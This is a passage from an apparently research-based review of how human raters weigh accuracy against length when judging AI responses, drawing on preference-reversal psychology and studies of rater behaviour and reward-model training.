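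Considerably fewer people seem to choose lexically when surveys ask follow-up questions. Among Norwegian car commuters who seemed to choose lexically, 36 percent confirmed that one attribute had decided their choices. If that share were typical of all three travel surveys, about 7 to 14 percent of all respondents would have chosen lexically by their own account, rather than 20 to 40 percent.

### The quality of lives against their number

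The trade-off is unusually pure in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. A small population of very happy people has higher quality (more happiness per person), but a large population of less happy people may have more happiness in total. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked members of the public to choose between such populations.

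In one experiment, participants learned a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to 100 (the best bliss imaginable). They compared 1,000 people at level 100 with a series of larger but less happy populations, and rated which would be better from 1 (definitely the smaller population) to 7 (definitely the larger one), with 4 meaning equally good. Half were told to go with their gut reaction and half to think long and hard. The average ratings for happy populations were as follows.

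| Larger population | Gut reaction | Careful thought |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at level 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at level 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at level 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at level 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at level 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

The last three rows resemble the switching-point test. Multiplying the larger population by 10,000 moved the average by less than a third of a point, and people still favored the 1,000 happiest lives over a billion at level 50. The average shifted much more across the first three rows, where only the quality gap changes. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people have a minimum acceptable level of happiness, somewhere above 50, and that no number of extra people makes up for falling below it, which would be a kind of threshold priority.

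In another of their experiments, 789 people compared populations that differed only in size, in which everyone was equally happy or equally unhappy. For happy lives, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 (an average of 5.12 on a similar scale), leaned only slightly towards 10 million over 1 million (4.33), and slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion (3.71). Diminishing returns alone could therefore be a simpler explanation of why people wouldn't accept a drop in happiness in exchange for more lives.

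The answers about unhappy lives fit this explanation. When only size differed, participants preferred the smaller unhappy population in every comparison, so numbers still mattered. Participants also preferred 100,000 people at level −50 to 1,000 people at −100, where each person suffered more. They became roughly indifferent when the larger population grew to a billion, so a large enough quantity did offset the gap in quality.

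These are group averages, and participants disagreed widely (the standard deviations were around 2 points on a 7-point scale), so they don't show how many participants would have refused every trade. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, a summary of two outside evaluations, Reinstein calls the work a strong start that needs follow-up.

### When people choose lexically

People seem more likely to follow one attribute when they consider it much more important than the other. In Slovic's second experiment, the students divided 100 points between the two attributes in each pair to show how important each was. For gift packages of cash and coupons, the more important attribute got an average of 73 points, and 88 percent of choices followed it. For athletes who differed in sit-ups and chin-ups, it got an average of 58 points, and 64 percent of choices followed it. Across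 all ten pairs, the relationship was moderate (rank correlation 0.52).

People also have more reason to judge by one attribute at a time when they have many options. Slovic describes Tversky's model of elimination by aspects, in which a car buyer might first discard every car without an automatic transmission, then every car over $4,000, and so on until one is left. This saves a lot of work when there are many cars, but very little when there are two. Raters who compare two responses at a time therefore have less reason to choose this way than raters who rank a whole batch.

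When a trade has moral stakes, people may refuse it however large the quantity offered. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by Rozin and Royzman (2001), who asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and give other people intense pleasure. Nobody would press it for 10 minutes of pleasure, or for a minute of pleasure for each of 10 people. When Rozin and Royzman asked how many minutes would be enough, the lowest answer was 800. When they asked how many people would be enough, all but one participant said no number would be enough.

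That is Mill's test almost word for word, and the answers look lexical. But people give moderate exchange rates when they only have to evaluate an outcome. In another of Caviola and colleagues' experiments, participants imagined a world in which some people felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, they thought about 76 percent would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Some of the refusals in the pilot may reflect an unwillingness to cause harm, rather than a belief that no amount of pleasure outweighs a minute of pain. The pilot had only 14 participants, so it's hard to say more.

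*Prominence effect in healthcare priority setting* argues that decision-makers who allocate scarce medical resources find it so hard to weigh some people's lives against those of more distant people that they fall back on whichever value seems most important and defensible. A rater who judges medical advice may be drawn to accuracy in a similar way.

Difficulty alone can have the same effect, but it favors the attribute that is easiest to compare. In the population experiments, that was quality. Participants could see at a glance that level 60 is better than level 40, but they had to multiply to compare totals. In one experiment on happy populations, 86 percent correctly gave the average happiness of 4,000 people at level 60, but only 35 percent correctly gave the total. Careful thought also moved people towards the larger populations, which suggests that some of the apparent priority for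 quality was a shortcut. With AI responses, quantity is usually easier to compare. A rater can see immediately which response is longer but has to check the claims in both to find errors, so a rater who takes the shortcut is more likely to put quantity first.

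## How do raters of AI responses weigh accuracy against length?

Raters of AI responses tend to prefer longer ones, and many penalize factual errors surprisingly little. Raters can only weigh the errors they notice, so much of the evidence fits two explanations. They may be making a graded trade-off in which errors carry little weight, or they may be people who would put accuracy first if they could see the errors.

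### Flawed answers at two lengths

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came fairly close to the switching-point design by varying errors and length separately. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 questions that need no special expertise. The answers were of six kinds, each written at about 100 words and at about 50. One kind was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor errors, and one had about three major errors. The other two kinds had no factual errors but had the spelling or grammar of someone learning English.

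The major errors were obvious. In the answer about dealing with stress, they included advice to drink 10 cups of coffee a day, watch at least five hours of Netflix, and try "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, such as 10 hours as the recommended amount of sleep.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers compared every pair of answers to each question, in both orders, and could declare a tie. Another 20 people, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the same comparisons. Wu and Aji call them experts, though they had no particular expertise in the subjects of the questions.

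The results are Elo ratings, best known from chess. They use the Bradley–Terry formula, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Poor grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
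| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers rated a long answer with three major errors 55 points above a short answer with none, which means they would pick the long one about 58 percent of the time, counting ties as half. They also rated it slightly above a long answer with poor grammar. Wu and Aji conclude that raters penalize factual errors less than shortness or bad grammar. This is true of the crowd workers, but the experts rated the long answer with major errors far below the other two.

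The experts' ratings look like a graded trade-off between accuracy and length. They preferred a long answer with one minor error to a short correct one (65 percent), were indifferent when the long answer had three minor errors, and preferred the short correct one when the long answer had major errors (69 percent). They seem to have valued 50 extra words about as much as avoiding three minor errors. Threshold priority could produce the same pattern if the experts ignored small differences in accuracy and had different thresholds.

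The experts' ratings are rough because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so a gap of 50 points could easily be chance. The crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons, but no worker made more than 20. Neither set of ratings can show how any one person chose. The study also tested only two lengths, so it can't show whether the experts would have accepted major errors in exchange for a much longer answer.

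### How much an error costs

Researchers can also estimate how much errors affect ratings without deliberately adding errors to the responses. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked each text for ten types of error. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the rating.

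Refusing to answer lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered them much less. Four types of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no measurable effect, but they appeared in under 1 percent of texts, which is too few to conclude much.

The regression probably underestimates how much raters disliked the factual errors they saw. It relies on marks from the second group of workers, who agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). When the marks are often wrong, the flawed and accurate categories each include texts that belong in the other, so the difference in their ratings shrinks. The ratings are also averages over several people, so a strict priority held by only some raters wouldn't show.

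Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, studied choices instead of ratings. They used about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI models and pick the better response. GPT-4-Turbo labeled the responses on 28 properties, such as friendliness and the number of errors of each severity, and a word count supplied the 29th. The statistical model is

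$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \varphi_i\Big),$$

where $\varphi_i$ is 1 if A is ahead on property $i$, −1 if B is ahead, and 0 if they are level. The weight $\alpha_i$ shows how much the property matters. If a response is ahead on that property alone, users choose it with probability $\sigma(\alpha_i)$.

Averaged over different kinds of questions, the probability that users preferred a response for having fewer severe errors was 63 percent, compared with 52 percent for fewer moderate errors and 49 percent for fewer minor ones. So users gave severe errors some weight and were close to indifferent about the rest. For GPT-4-Turbo, the figures were 76, 58 and 50 percent. Length was among the three properties users liked most in responses to requests for advice, casual conversation and factual questions.

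If all users had noticed severe errors and put them strictly first, the 63 percent would have been close to 100. But people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they may struggle to notice errors. The model also has trade-offs built in, because it adds up weights. A probability of 63 percent corresponds to a weight of 0.53 and a probability of 60 percent to a weight of 0.41, so two advantages at 60 percent together outweigh a severe error. And because the model records only which response is longer, it treats a lead of 10 words the same as a lead of 500 and can't reveal a switching point.

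All three studies used models that developers have long since replaced, so the estimated weights may be out of date. Newer models make different mistakes, possibly ones that are harder to spot, so whether raters saw the errors matters at least as much for newer preference data.

### Missed errors and accepted errors

Missed errors and accepted errors leave the same record in a preference dataset.

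Pairs of equally long answers help to distinguish raters who trade accuracy for length from raters who miss errors, because neither answer has extra length to make up for an error. Raters who always put accuracy first and raters who weigh it against length should both pick the correct answer if they notice the errors in the other. Yet the ratings in Wu and Aji's study imply that crowd workers picked a long correct answer over a long answer with three major errors only 59 percent of the time. Many must have missed the errors or been inattentive.

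Wu and Aji then asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. For accuracy, crowd workers rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with major errors 955. They weren't trading accuracy for length, because they were judging only accuracy and both kinds of answer were short. The experts were better at spotting errors, but length affected their judgments too. Among answers without errors, they rated long ones 1180 for accuracy and short ones 1040.

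Missed errors could account for most of the apparent trade-off in that study. Suppose that every rater puts accuracy strictly first but notices the errors in only a share $d$ of comparisons. When they notice, they pick the correct answer. When they don't, they choose as they would between two correct answers. At equal length, the raters who miss the errors split evenly, so the correct answer wins with probability

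$$P = d + \frac{1-d}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad d = 2P - 1.$$

For three major errors, $d$ is about 19 percent for crowd workers and 65 percent for experts. When the flawed answer is long and the correct one is short, raters who miss the errors should pick the short one about a third of the time, as raters do when both answers are correct. The table compares the resulting predictions with the percentages that the Elo ratings imply.

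| Errors in the long answer | Crowd workers picking the short correct answer: from ratings | Predicted | Experts picking the short correct answer: from ratings | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor | 35% | 37% | 35% | 37% |
| About three minor | 41% | 44% | 51% | 58% |
| About three major | 42% | 46% | 69% | 76% |

The predictions are fairly close, even though the calculation assumes that nobody trades accuracy for length. The experts' apparent rate of 50 words for three minor errors might therefore mostly reflect how often they noticed minor errors. The predictions are all slightly too high, which could mean that some raters saw an error and accepted it. But the percentages from the ratings already assume that each kind of answer has a single score, so the actual win rates for these pairs would be a better test.

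An answer's tone also affects whether raters notice its errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. They checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error and compared their findings with the crowd workers' marks. The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, but the crowd workers thought the cautious texts contained more.

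The cautious texts also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. A crowd worker who strictly prioritized accuracy might therefore have chosen an assertive text over the shorter, more accurate one.

People miss errors in AI answers even when their only task is to judge whether the answers are correct. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people, mostly professionals whose jobs involve analysis or decisions, whether GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions were correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had planted an error in the final yes-or-no conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. Participants recognized correct answers as correct 72 to 81 percent of the time. They caught wrong answers an estimated 25 percent of the time when the answers were short, 54 percent when they were of medium length,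 and 31 percent when they were long.

That is strong evidence that missed errors are common, at least for this kind of reasoning, but much weaker evidence about length. The short answers were the hardest to judge, though they should have been the easiest if longer texts simply hid errors better. The researchers also grouped the answers by length afterwards instead of writing each one at several lengths. With seven wrong answers in three groups, the differences between groups may be due to which questions ended up in each. The longest answer had only 150 words.

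Raters choosing between responses may not read far enough to find an error. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 response pairs, so 300 crowd workers had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The workers skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially in the one they rejected (about 22 words on average, compared with 16 in the one they chose). A mistake in the last lines of a long response therefore has a good chance of going unread. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't record which responses contained errors, and workers who read less didn't disagree with each other more.

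There is also some evidence that raters accept errors they notice. When Wu and Aji asked the experts only about accuracy, a single minor error lowered the rating of a long answer by 90 points. When they asked for an overall choice, it lowered the rating by only 25. Some experts may have seen the error but thought it unimportant, which would be reasonable for an invented name in advice about stress. But the accuracy question may also have made them look harder for errors, and with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

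The clearest examples come from GPT-4 as an automated judge. It sometimes named the errors in a long answer in its written explanation and still chose that answer over a short correct one. None of these studies asked people which errors they had seen in the responses they chose between.

### Lawyers and longer documents

Crowd workers' judgments of short texts are a poor guide to how specialists judge long ones. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience to judge AI-written legal work. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and included outlining a reply brief and checking a contract for clauses triggered by a change of control.

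Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The researchers set the levels by asking for more or less analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. Quality here therefore includes much more than accuracy, and completeness depends partly on quantity.

On each task, a lawyer either compared the three documents in pairs or scored each one with a rubric, a checklist written by legal experts. The rubrics add points for things a good document should contain and subtract points for hallucinations, irrelevant material and other faults. Such a rubric is a graded rule because points gained for good content can offset points lost for faults, at fixed rates.

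The comparisons recovered the intended order far better than the rubrics did. When the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match. The gap was smaller for single judgments, which favored the document of higher intended quality 67 percent of the time with comparisons and 54 percent with rubrics. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring one document with a rubric took 4.7. All eight AI models tested as judges also did better with comparisons.

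The rubrics did badly mainly because two documents of different quality got the same number of points on a given criterion about three quarters of the time. Removing the deductions for faults barely changed the ranking based on the lawyers' scores, so the deductions weren't the cause. The lawyers may have recognized good work in ways that the checklists didn't capture.

The lawyers may also have been responding to length. In 99.3 percent of the comparisons, the document of higher intended quality was also the longer one. If the lawyers had always picked the longer document, they would have matched the intended order nearly every time, but they matched it 67 percent of the time. The original data can't show how much length helped them match it.

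To find out, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge some of their earlier pairs again, with the length difference reversed. The excellent document stayed the same. Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000.

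| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent document wins, original lengths | Excellent document wins, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The fall of 26.7 percentage points is large, although with only 12 lawyers it is uncertain (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 11 to 41 points). Yang and colleagues divide the original preference into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ for everything else:

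$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

Using the overall win rates, $L$ is 13.3 points and $Q$ is 7.0 points. Before the reversal, the excellent document's win rate was 20.3 points above the 50 percent expected by chance, and about 66 percent of that advantage was associated with length. The confidence interval for this share is very wide, from about 44 to 94 percent.

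The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the weaker document changed nothing else that mattered. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model that has to write twice as much may add useful analysis. If such improvements caused 10 of the 26.7 points, $L$ would fall to about 8.3 points and the share to 41 percent. Yang and colleagues also warn that the 66 percent needn't be bias at all, because a longer legal document may cover more exceptions and counterarguments, which a lawyer can reasonably value.

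The two equations imply that the excellent document would win 57 percent of the time if lengths were balanced. This is close to the 54 percent for the rubrics, so length might explain much of the comparisons' advantage in single judgments. But the two figures cover different sets of judgments, and nobody has adjusted the rubric scores for length.

The reversal is good evidence that most of these lawyers either didn't put the intended quality strictly first or didn't perceive it reliably, since otherwise they would have stuck with the excellent document. But the win rates don't show that they traded quality against length, because the same rates could arise without anyone weighing one against the other. If 14 percent of the judgments depended only on quality, 27 percent only on length, and the remaining 59 percent were coin flips, the excellent document would win about 70 percent of the time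 before the reversal and 44 percent after it, as it actually did.

The lawyers may also have used length more as a tiebreaker than as something to weigh against quality. In the original comparisons, the excellent or good document won 64 percent of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length gaps (up to 337 words longer) and 66 percent in the quarter with the largest (over 960 words longer). If the lawyers had traded quality against length at a fixed rate, they should have chosen it more often when the gap was larger. The size of the gap wouldn't matter to a lawyer who took the longer document only when neither seemed clearly better. Diminishing returns to length could also explain the result, and the largest gaps may come from tasks where every document was long.

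The lawyers may often have seen no clear difference in quality because they worked quickly. Half the pairs differed in length by roughly 600 words or more, but 1.9 minutes is only enough to read around 460 words at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute. Each document appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers didn't have to read everything afresh, but they were probably still skimming.

Lawyers with at most 7 years' experience chose the document of higher intended quality about 74 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those with 20 years or more. Since that document was almost always longer, the senior lawyers might have been worse at recognizing the intended quality or less impressed by length. The lawyers' overall preferences don't show which.

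### Why an additive formula can fit so well

A simple sum of attributes sometimes predicts raters' choices almost perfectly, which seems to be strong evidence that they weigh all the attributes together. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give an example from speech in *SpeechCritic*. Native Japanese speakers heard an English recording and two Japanese versions of it, and picked the better version. They then judged which version was better, or whether the two tied, on each of five dimensions: the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults.

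Three listeners judged each pair on five dimensions. For each dimension, the researchers subtracted the votes for B from the votes for A and divided the difference by the number of listeners, then added the five results with equal weights. This sum predicted the majority's overall choice in 93.0 percent of 302 pairs. A model that could weight the dimensions differently did no better, at 92.1 percent. For Spanish versions of English recordings, where listeners agreed less, the equal-weight sum predicted the majority's choice in 82.6 percent of pairs.

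But the formula describes group votes, and it can predict them even when each listener has strict priorities. Suppose three listeners agree that version A is better on voice and emotion, B is better on timing, and the two are tied on everything else. One listener puts voice strictly first, another emotion, and the third timing, so A wins by two votes to one. The equal-weight sum also favors A, which leads on two dimensions to B's one. If listeners differ enough in what they put first, each dimension decides some of the votes, and the majority will usually choose the version that leads on more dimensions.

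The formula would also do well if most pairs involved no conflict between dimensions. Listeners rated the two versions as tied on about 55 percent of the dimensions, so a typical pair differed on only about two of the five. If one version is better on both, a lexical rule, a threshold rule and a weighted sum all rank it first.

The order of the questions may also have contributed to the result. Listeners picked the overall winner before judging the dimensions, so they may have been inclined to favor that winner on timing or emotion. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar effect among crowd workers, who found more factual errors in a response when the researchers showed it with the wrong prompt, although its facts hadn't changed. Huo and colleagues say their result doesn't establish that the equal-weight sum causes the overall preference.

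Fitting each listener's choices separately would be more informative, and it is possible in principle because all 20 listeners judged a shared set of 30 pairs. But distinguishing a strict priority from a heavy weight requires pairs in which the dimensions conflict, and 30 pairs may not include many of these. For accuracy and length, distinguishing them would require the switching-point design, which none of the studies described here used.

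## Does the way of asking change the trade-off?

People tend to put more weight on the attribute they consider most important when they choose between two options than when they work out how much of one attribute would make up for another. They can also prefer one option when they see the two side by side but rate the other higher when they see each alone. The exchange rate a developer recovers from a preference dataset therefore depends partly on how the raters were asked.

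### Five questions about one pair

In the earlier example, Response A has no errors and 3 useful points, while Response B has one error and 8 useful points. A rater who deducts 6 points for an error values A at 3 and B at 2. A researcher could ask the rater about this pair in at least five ways.

| Method | Question | Graded rater, an error costs 6 points | Lexical rater, quality first |
|---|---|---|---|
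| Forced choice | Which is better? | A | A |
| Choice with a strength scale | Which is better, and by how much? | A, slightly | A, perhaps by a lot |
| Separate ratings | How good is this response, from 1 to 7? | Perhaps 4 for both | A above B, if the scale has enough steps |
| Matching | How many useful points would B need to be as good as A? | 9 | No number is enough |
| Willingness to pay | How much would you pay to get A instead of B? | The price of one useful point | No limit, if accuracy also outranks money |

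The forced choice shows only that an error outweighs 5 points for this rater. "Slightly" suggests that it doesn't outweigh many more than 5, but raters differ in what they mean by the word. In matching, the rater gives the exchange rate in one answer by saying that B needs 9 points to equal A's 3. Matching also reveals a strict priority, as long as raters can answer "no number".

If a rater gives a single price for getting A instead of B, that price combines the effect of the error with the effect of the 5 extra points, so a researcher needs a separate price for each. If the rater would pay 60 cents to remove the error and 10 cents for each extra point, then removing the error is worth as much to the rater as 6 extra points.

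Psychologists have known for decades that the rate at which people trade one thing for another often depends on how they are asked. Everything so far has assumed that a rater uses the same rate whatever the question.

### Choosing and matching

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, described two road safety programs. One would hold yearly casualties to 500 for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between them, 67 percent took the safer program.

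In the matching version, people saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. If the missing figure was the cost of the safer program, for instance, anyone who wrote less than $55 million evidently thought that program wasn't worth $55 million. By this measure, only 4 percent favored the safer program.

The safer program costs $43 million more and prevents 70 more casualties, or about $614,000 per additional casualty prevented. Two thirds of the choices imply that preventing a casualty is worth more than that, while nearly all the matching answers imply that it is worth less.

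This is the prominence effect. Slovic had already found that people break ties in favor of the more important attribute, and the road programs show that the effect can also turn a small minority into a clear majority. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes the effect to the different goals of choosing and matching. To choose, people have to tell the options apart, and the most important attribute is a natural way to do so. To match, they have to make the options equal, which draws their attention to the amount of each attribute.

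Adding a strength scale to a forced choice probably doesn't stop people from favoring the option that is better on the more important attribute. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, compared several methods using options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. People favored the option that was better on the more important attribute most often when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one, less often when they rated the options, and least often when they matched the options or put a monetary value on them.

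A rater of AI responses might therefore say that B needs 7 useful points to equal A, which implies that an error offsets 4 points, but still pick A when B has 8. A reward model trained on this rater's choices would learn that an error offsets more than 5 points. Over many such pairs, the rater's choices would look closer to a strict priority for accuracy than the rater's matching answers would.

That prediction holds only if raters consider accuracy the most important attribute. If a rater thinks mainly about completeness, the same effect would exaggerate the value of quantity. None of these experiments used AI responses, so the size of the effect for such responses is unknown.

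Matching answers take more thought, but they may not give the true exchange rate, because people may underweight the important attribute when they match, as Slovic worried. Different numerical methods don't always agree with each other either. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) had people rate the attractiveness of gambles or name a buying price for them, and the two methods put the gambles in different orders. The results fit a theory in which the task changes how people combine the attributes, rather than the theory of Tversky and colleagues, in which the task changes how much weight each attribute gets.

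Mellers and colleagues also varied whether most gambles in the set had low or high expected values. This barely affected the ranking of the gambles, but it changed the spacing of the judgments. Scores of 6 and 4 may therefore be further apart in one batch of responses than in another, which is a problem when the gap is used to measure strength of preference.

### Alone and side by side

In both matching and choice, the rater sees two options together. Having raters judge each option separately can reverse the order, even when one option is better in every way that matters.

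In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale at a store where dinnerware usually cost $30 to $60 a set. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus 8 cups, 2 of them broken, and 8 saucers, 7 of them broken. The larger set had 31 intact pieces, and a buyer could throw away the 9 broken ones.

| How students saw the sets | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 9 of them broken |
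|---|---|---|
| One set alone | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Both sets side by side | $29.70 | $32.03 |

On average, students who saw only one set would pay $9.44 less for the larger one, while those who saw both would pay $2.33 more for it.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Most people don't know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot, but they do know that broken saucers are bad. When they see both sets together, they can easily see that the larger one has seven more intact pieces.

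An earlier experiment by Hsee involved a real trade-off between quality and quantity. One used music dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and another had 10,000 entries and looked new. People valued the newer-looking dictionary more when they saw each one alone, but valued the one with more entries more when they saw both together.

As Hsee points out, the prominence effect doesn't explain the dinnerware result, because the larger set contains everything in the smaller one and so there is no trade-off between them. The two effects can also have opposite results, since choosing instead of matching gives more weight to the more important attribute, while seeing options together gives more weight to whichever attribute is hard to judge alone.

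For AI responses, that could be either quality or quantity. If an error is obvious, the dinnerware result suggests that raters would penalize it more when rating responses separately than when comparing them, since a rater who sees only one response may not know whether 8 useful points is a lot for the question. But factual errors are often harder to see than broken saucers. A rater who sees only a response saying that Jacob Zuma is the president of South Africa may accept it, while one who also sees a response naming Cyril Ramaphosa has a reason to check. Raters would then give accuracy more weight in a comparison. The analogy with dinnerware is also imperfect because a reader who doesn't know which claim is wrong can't ignore it the way they could set aside a broken saucer.

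Bansal and colleagues' *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) tested both methods on AI responses. Raters either scored each response separately or compared responses in pairs, with the option to call them equal. The instructions gave the same quality criteria in both cases. Preferences inferred from the scores disagreed with the direct comparisons about 60 percent of the time, for both human and AI raters. Some of these disagreements probably involve ties, because two responses can get the same score even when a rater comparing them would slightly prefer one.

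Human raters tended to give denser responses higher scores, but to pick the more accurate response in a direct comparison. This may be because errors are harder to notice in a response read on its own, or because raters noticed the errors both times but cared more about them when comparing. Either way, a developer who turns separate scores into preference pairs may get a dataset that rewards quantity more than direct comparisons would. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues also ranked documents differently when comparing them than when scoring them with a rubric, but in that study the comparisons may have favored length.

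The better method depends on what the developer wants to predict. Hsee argues that side-by-side judgments are usually closer to the objective quality of the options, while separate judgments are often better at predicting how much people will enjoy what they get, because people usually experience one option at a time. Chatbot users, too, mostly see one response at a time. But a user can be satisfied with a response that contains an error they haven't noticed, so side-by-side judgments seem the better guide to accuracy.

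Expertise should reduce the difference between rating a response alone and comparing it with another. Hsee expects that people in the ice cream business could judge the size of a serving without seeing a second one. Similarly, a doctor might know how much a good answer about a drug should cover, and so have less need than a crowd worker for a second response to compare it with.

### Asking for a price

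In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use prices to collect cardinal feedback on AI responses. They argue that data showing which response is better, but not how much better, can't always identify the best model.

Their proof uses two models that respond differently to only two prompts, with Model 1 better on the first and Model 2 better on the second. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers Model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers Model 2. The developers' preference datasets are identical, so any training method that uses only the datasets has to select the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

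In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, and the other improves the style of two other responses. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far better if fixing the error is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2.

The theorem is correct, but it is about trade-offs between prompts, and an exchange rate between errors and useful points also applies within a single response. The theorem also doesn't imply that ordinary preference data usually select the wrong model. If one model is better on every prompt, there is no trade-off, and a developer who already knows that medical prompts matter most can give them extra weight. Still, trade-offs between prompts occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimization, the model did worse at the end than at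 the start on 27 of them.

The Bradley–Terry formula infers the size of a preference from how often people choose each response. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would pick a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and nearly everyone would pick sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also have only one judgment per pair, so they can't show how often people would choose each response.

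Whitfill and Slocum therefore hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers who had labeled AI responses before, to judge more than 25,000 pairs. The labelers picked the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Some of the labels use a reference improvement as the unit instead of money. This took an estimated 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing. In one pair with a high price, 6.34, the prompt asked about common data structures, and one response was a full answer while the other was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low price, 0.13, both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

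A reward model can then learn from the prices directly. If $w$ is the price of moving from response $y$ to response $y'$, training minimizes the squared error

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

over all the pairs. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough of these prices, covering every prompt and every pair of responses, the method always selects the best available model. Since only relative prices matter, they divide each labeler's prices by that labeler's standard deviation, so that someone who names high prices for everything doesn't dominate.

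To check the prices, they trained one model on the prices and another on the choices alone, then compared how well each predicted the prices of held-out pairs. The model trained on prices had 55.92 percent less error. This is good evidence that the prices aren't just noise, but weaker evidence that they measure how much people care, because only the first model had learned to predict these labelers' prices.

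They also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley–Terry model, since the distribution of prices is more peaked and has thinner tails than the model implies. This argument is less convincing because the model describes how choices vary for a given pair and doesn't specify how strengths are distributed across pairs.

### What training on prices achieved

The closest test of the theorem used pairs of simple models that differed on three prompts. Labelers gave a choice and a price for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on prices selected a model the labelers liked at least as much as the alternative in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods selected different models, the figures were 92 percent for prices and 33 percent for choices. So the prices contained information about trade-offs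 between prompts that the choices lacked.

In a second experiment, an existing reward model served as the rater. Training on its exact score differences produced responses that it scored 50 percent higher, on average, than responses produced by training on its choices. The prices people give are much noisier than the model's score differences, so this result is probably a best case.

The third experiment used the real prices to train Mistral-7B, a fairly small language model. Most results below are the percentage of held-out pairs that the trained model ranked the same way the labelers did.

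| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

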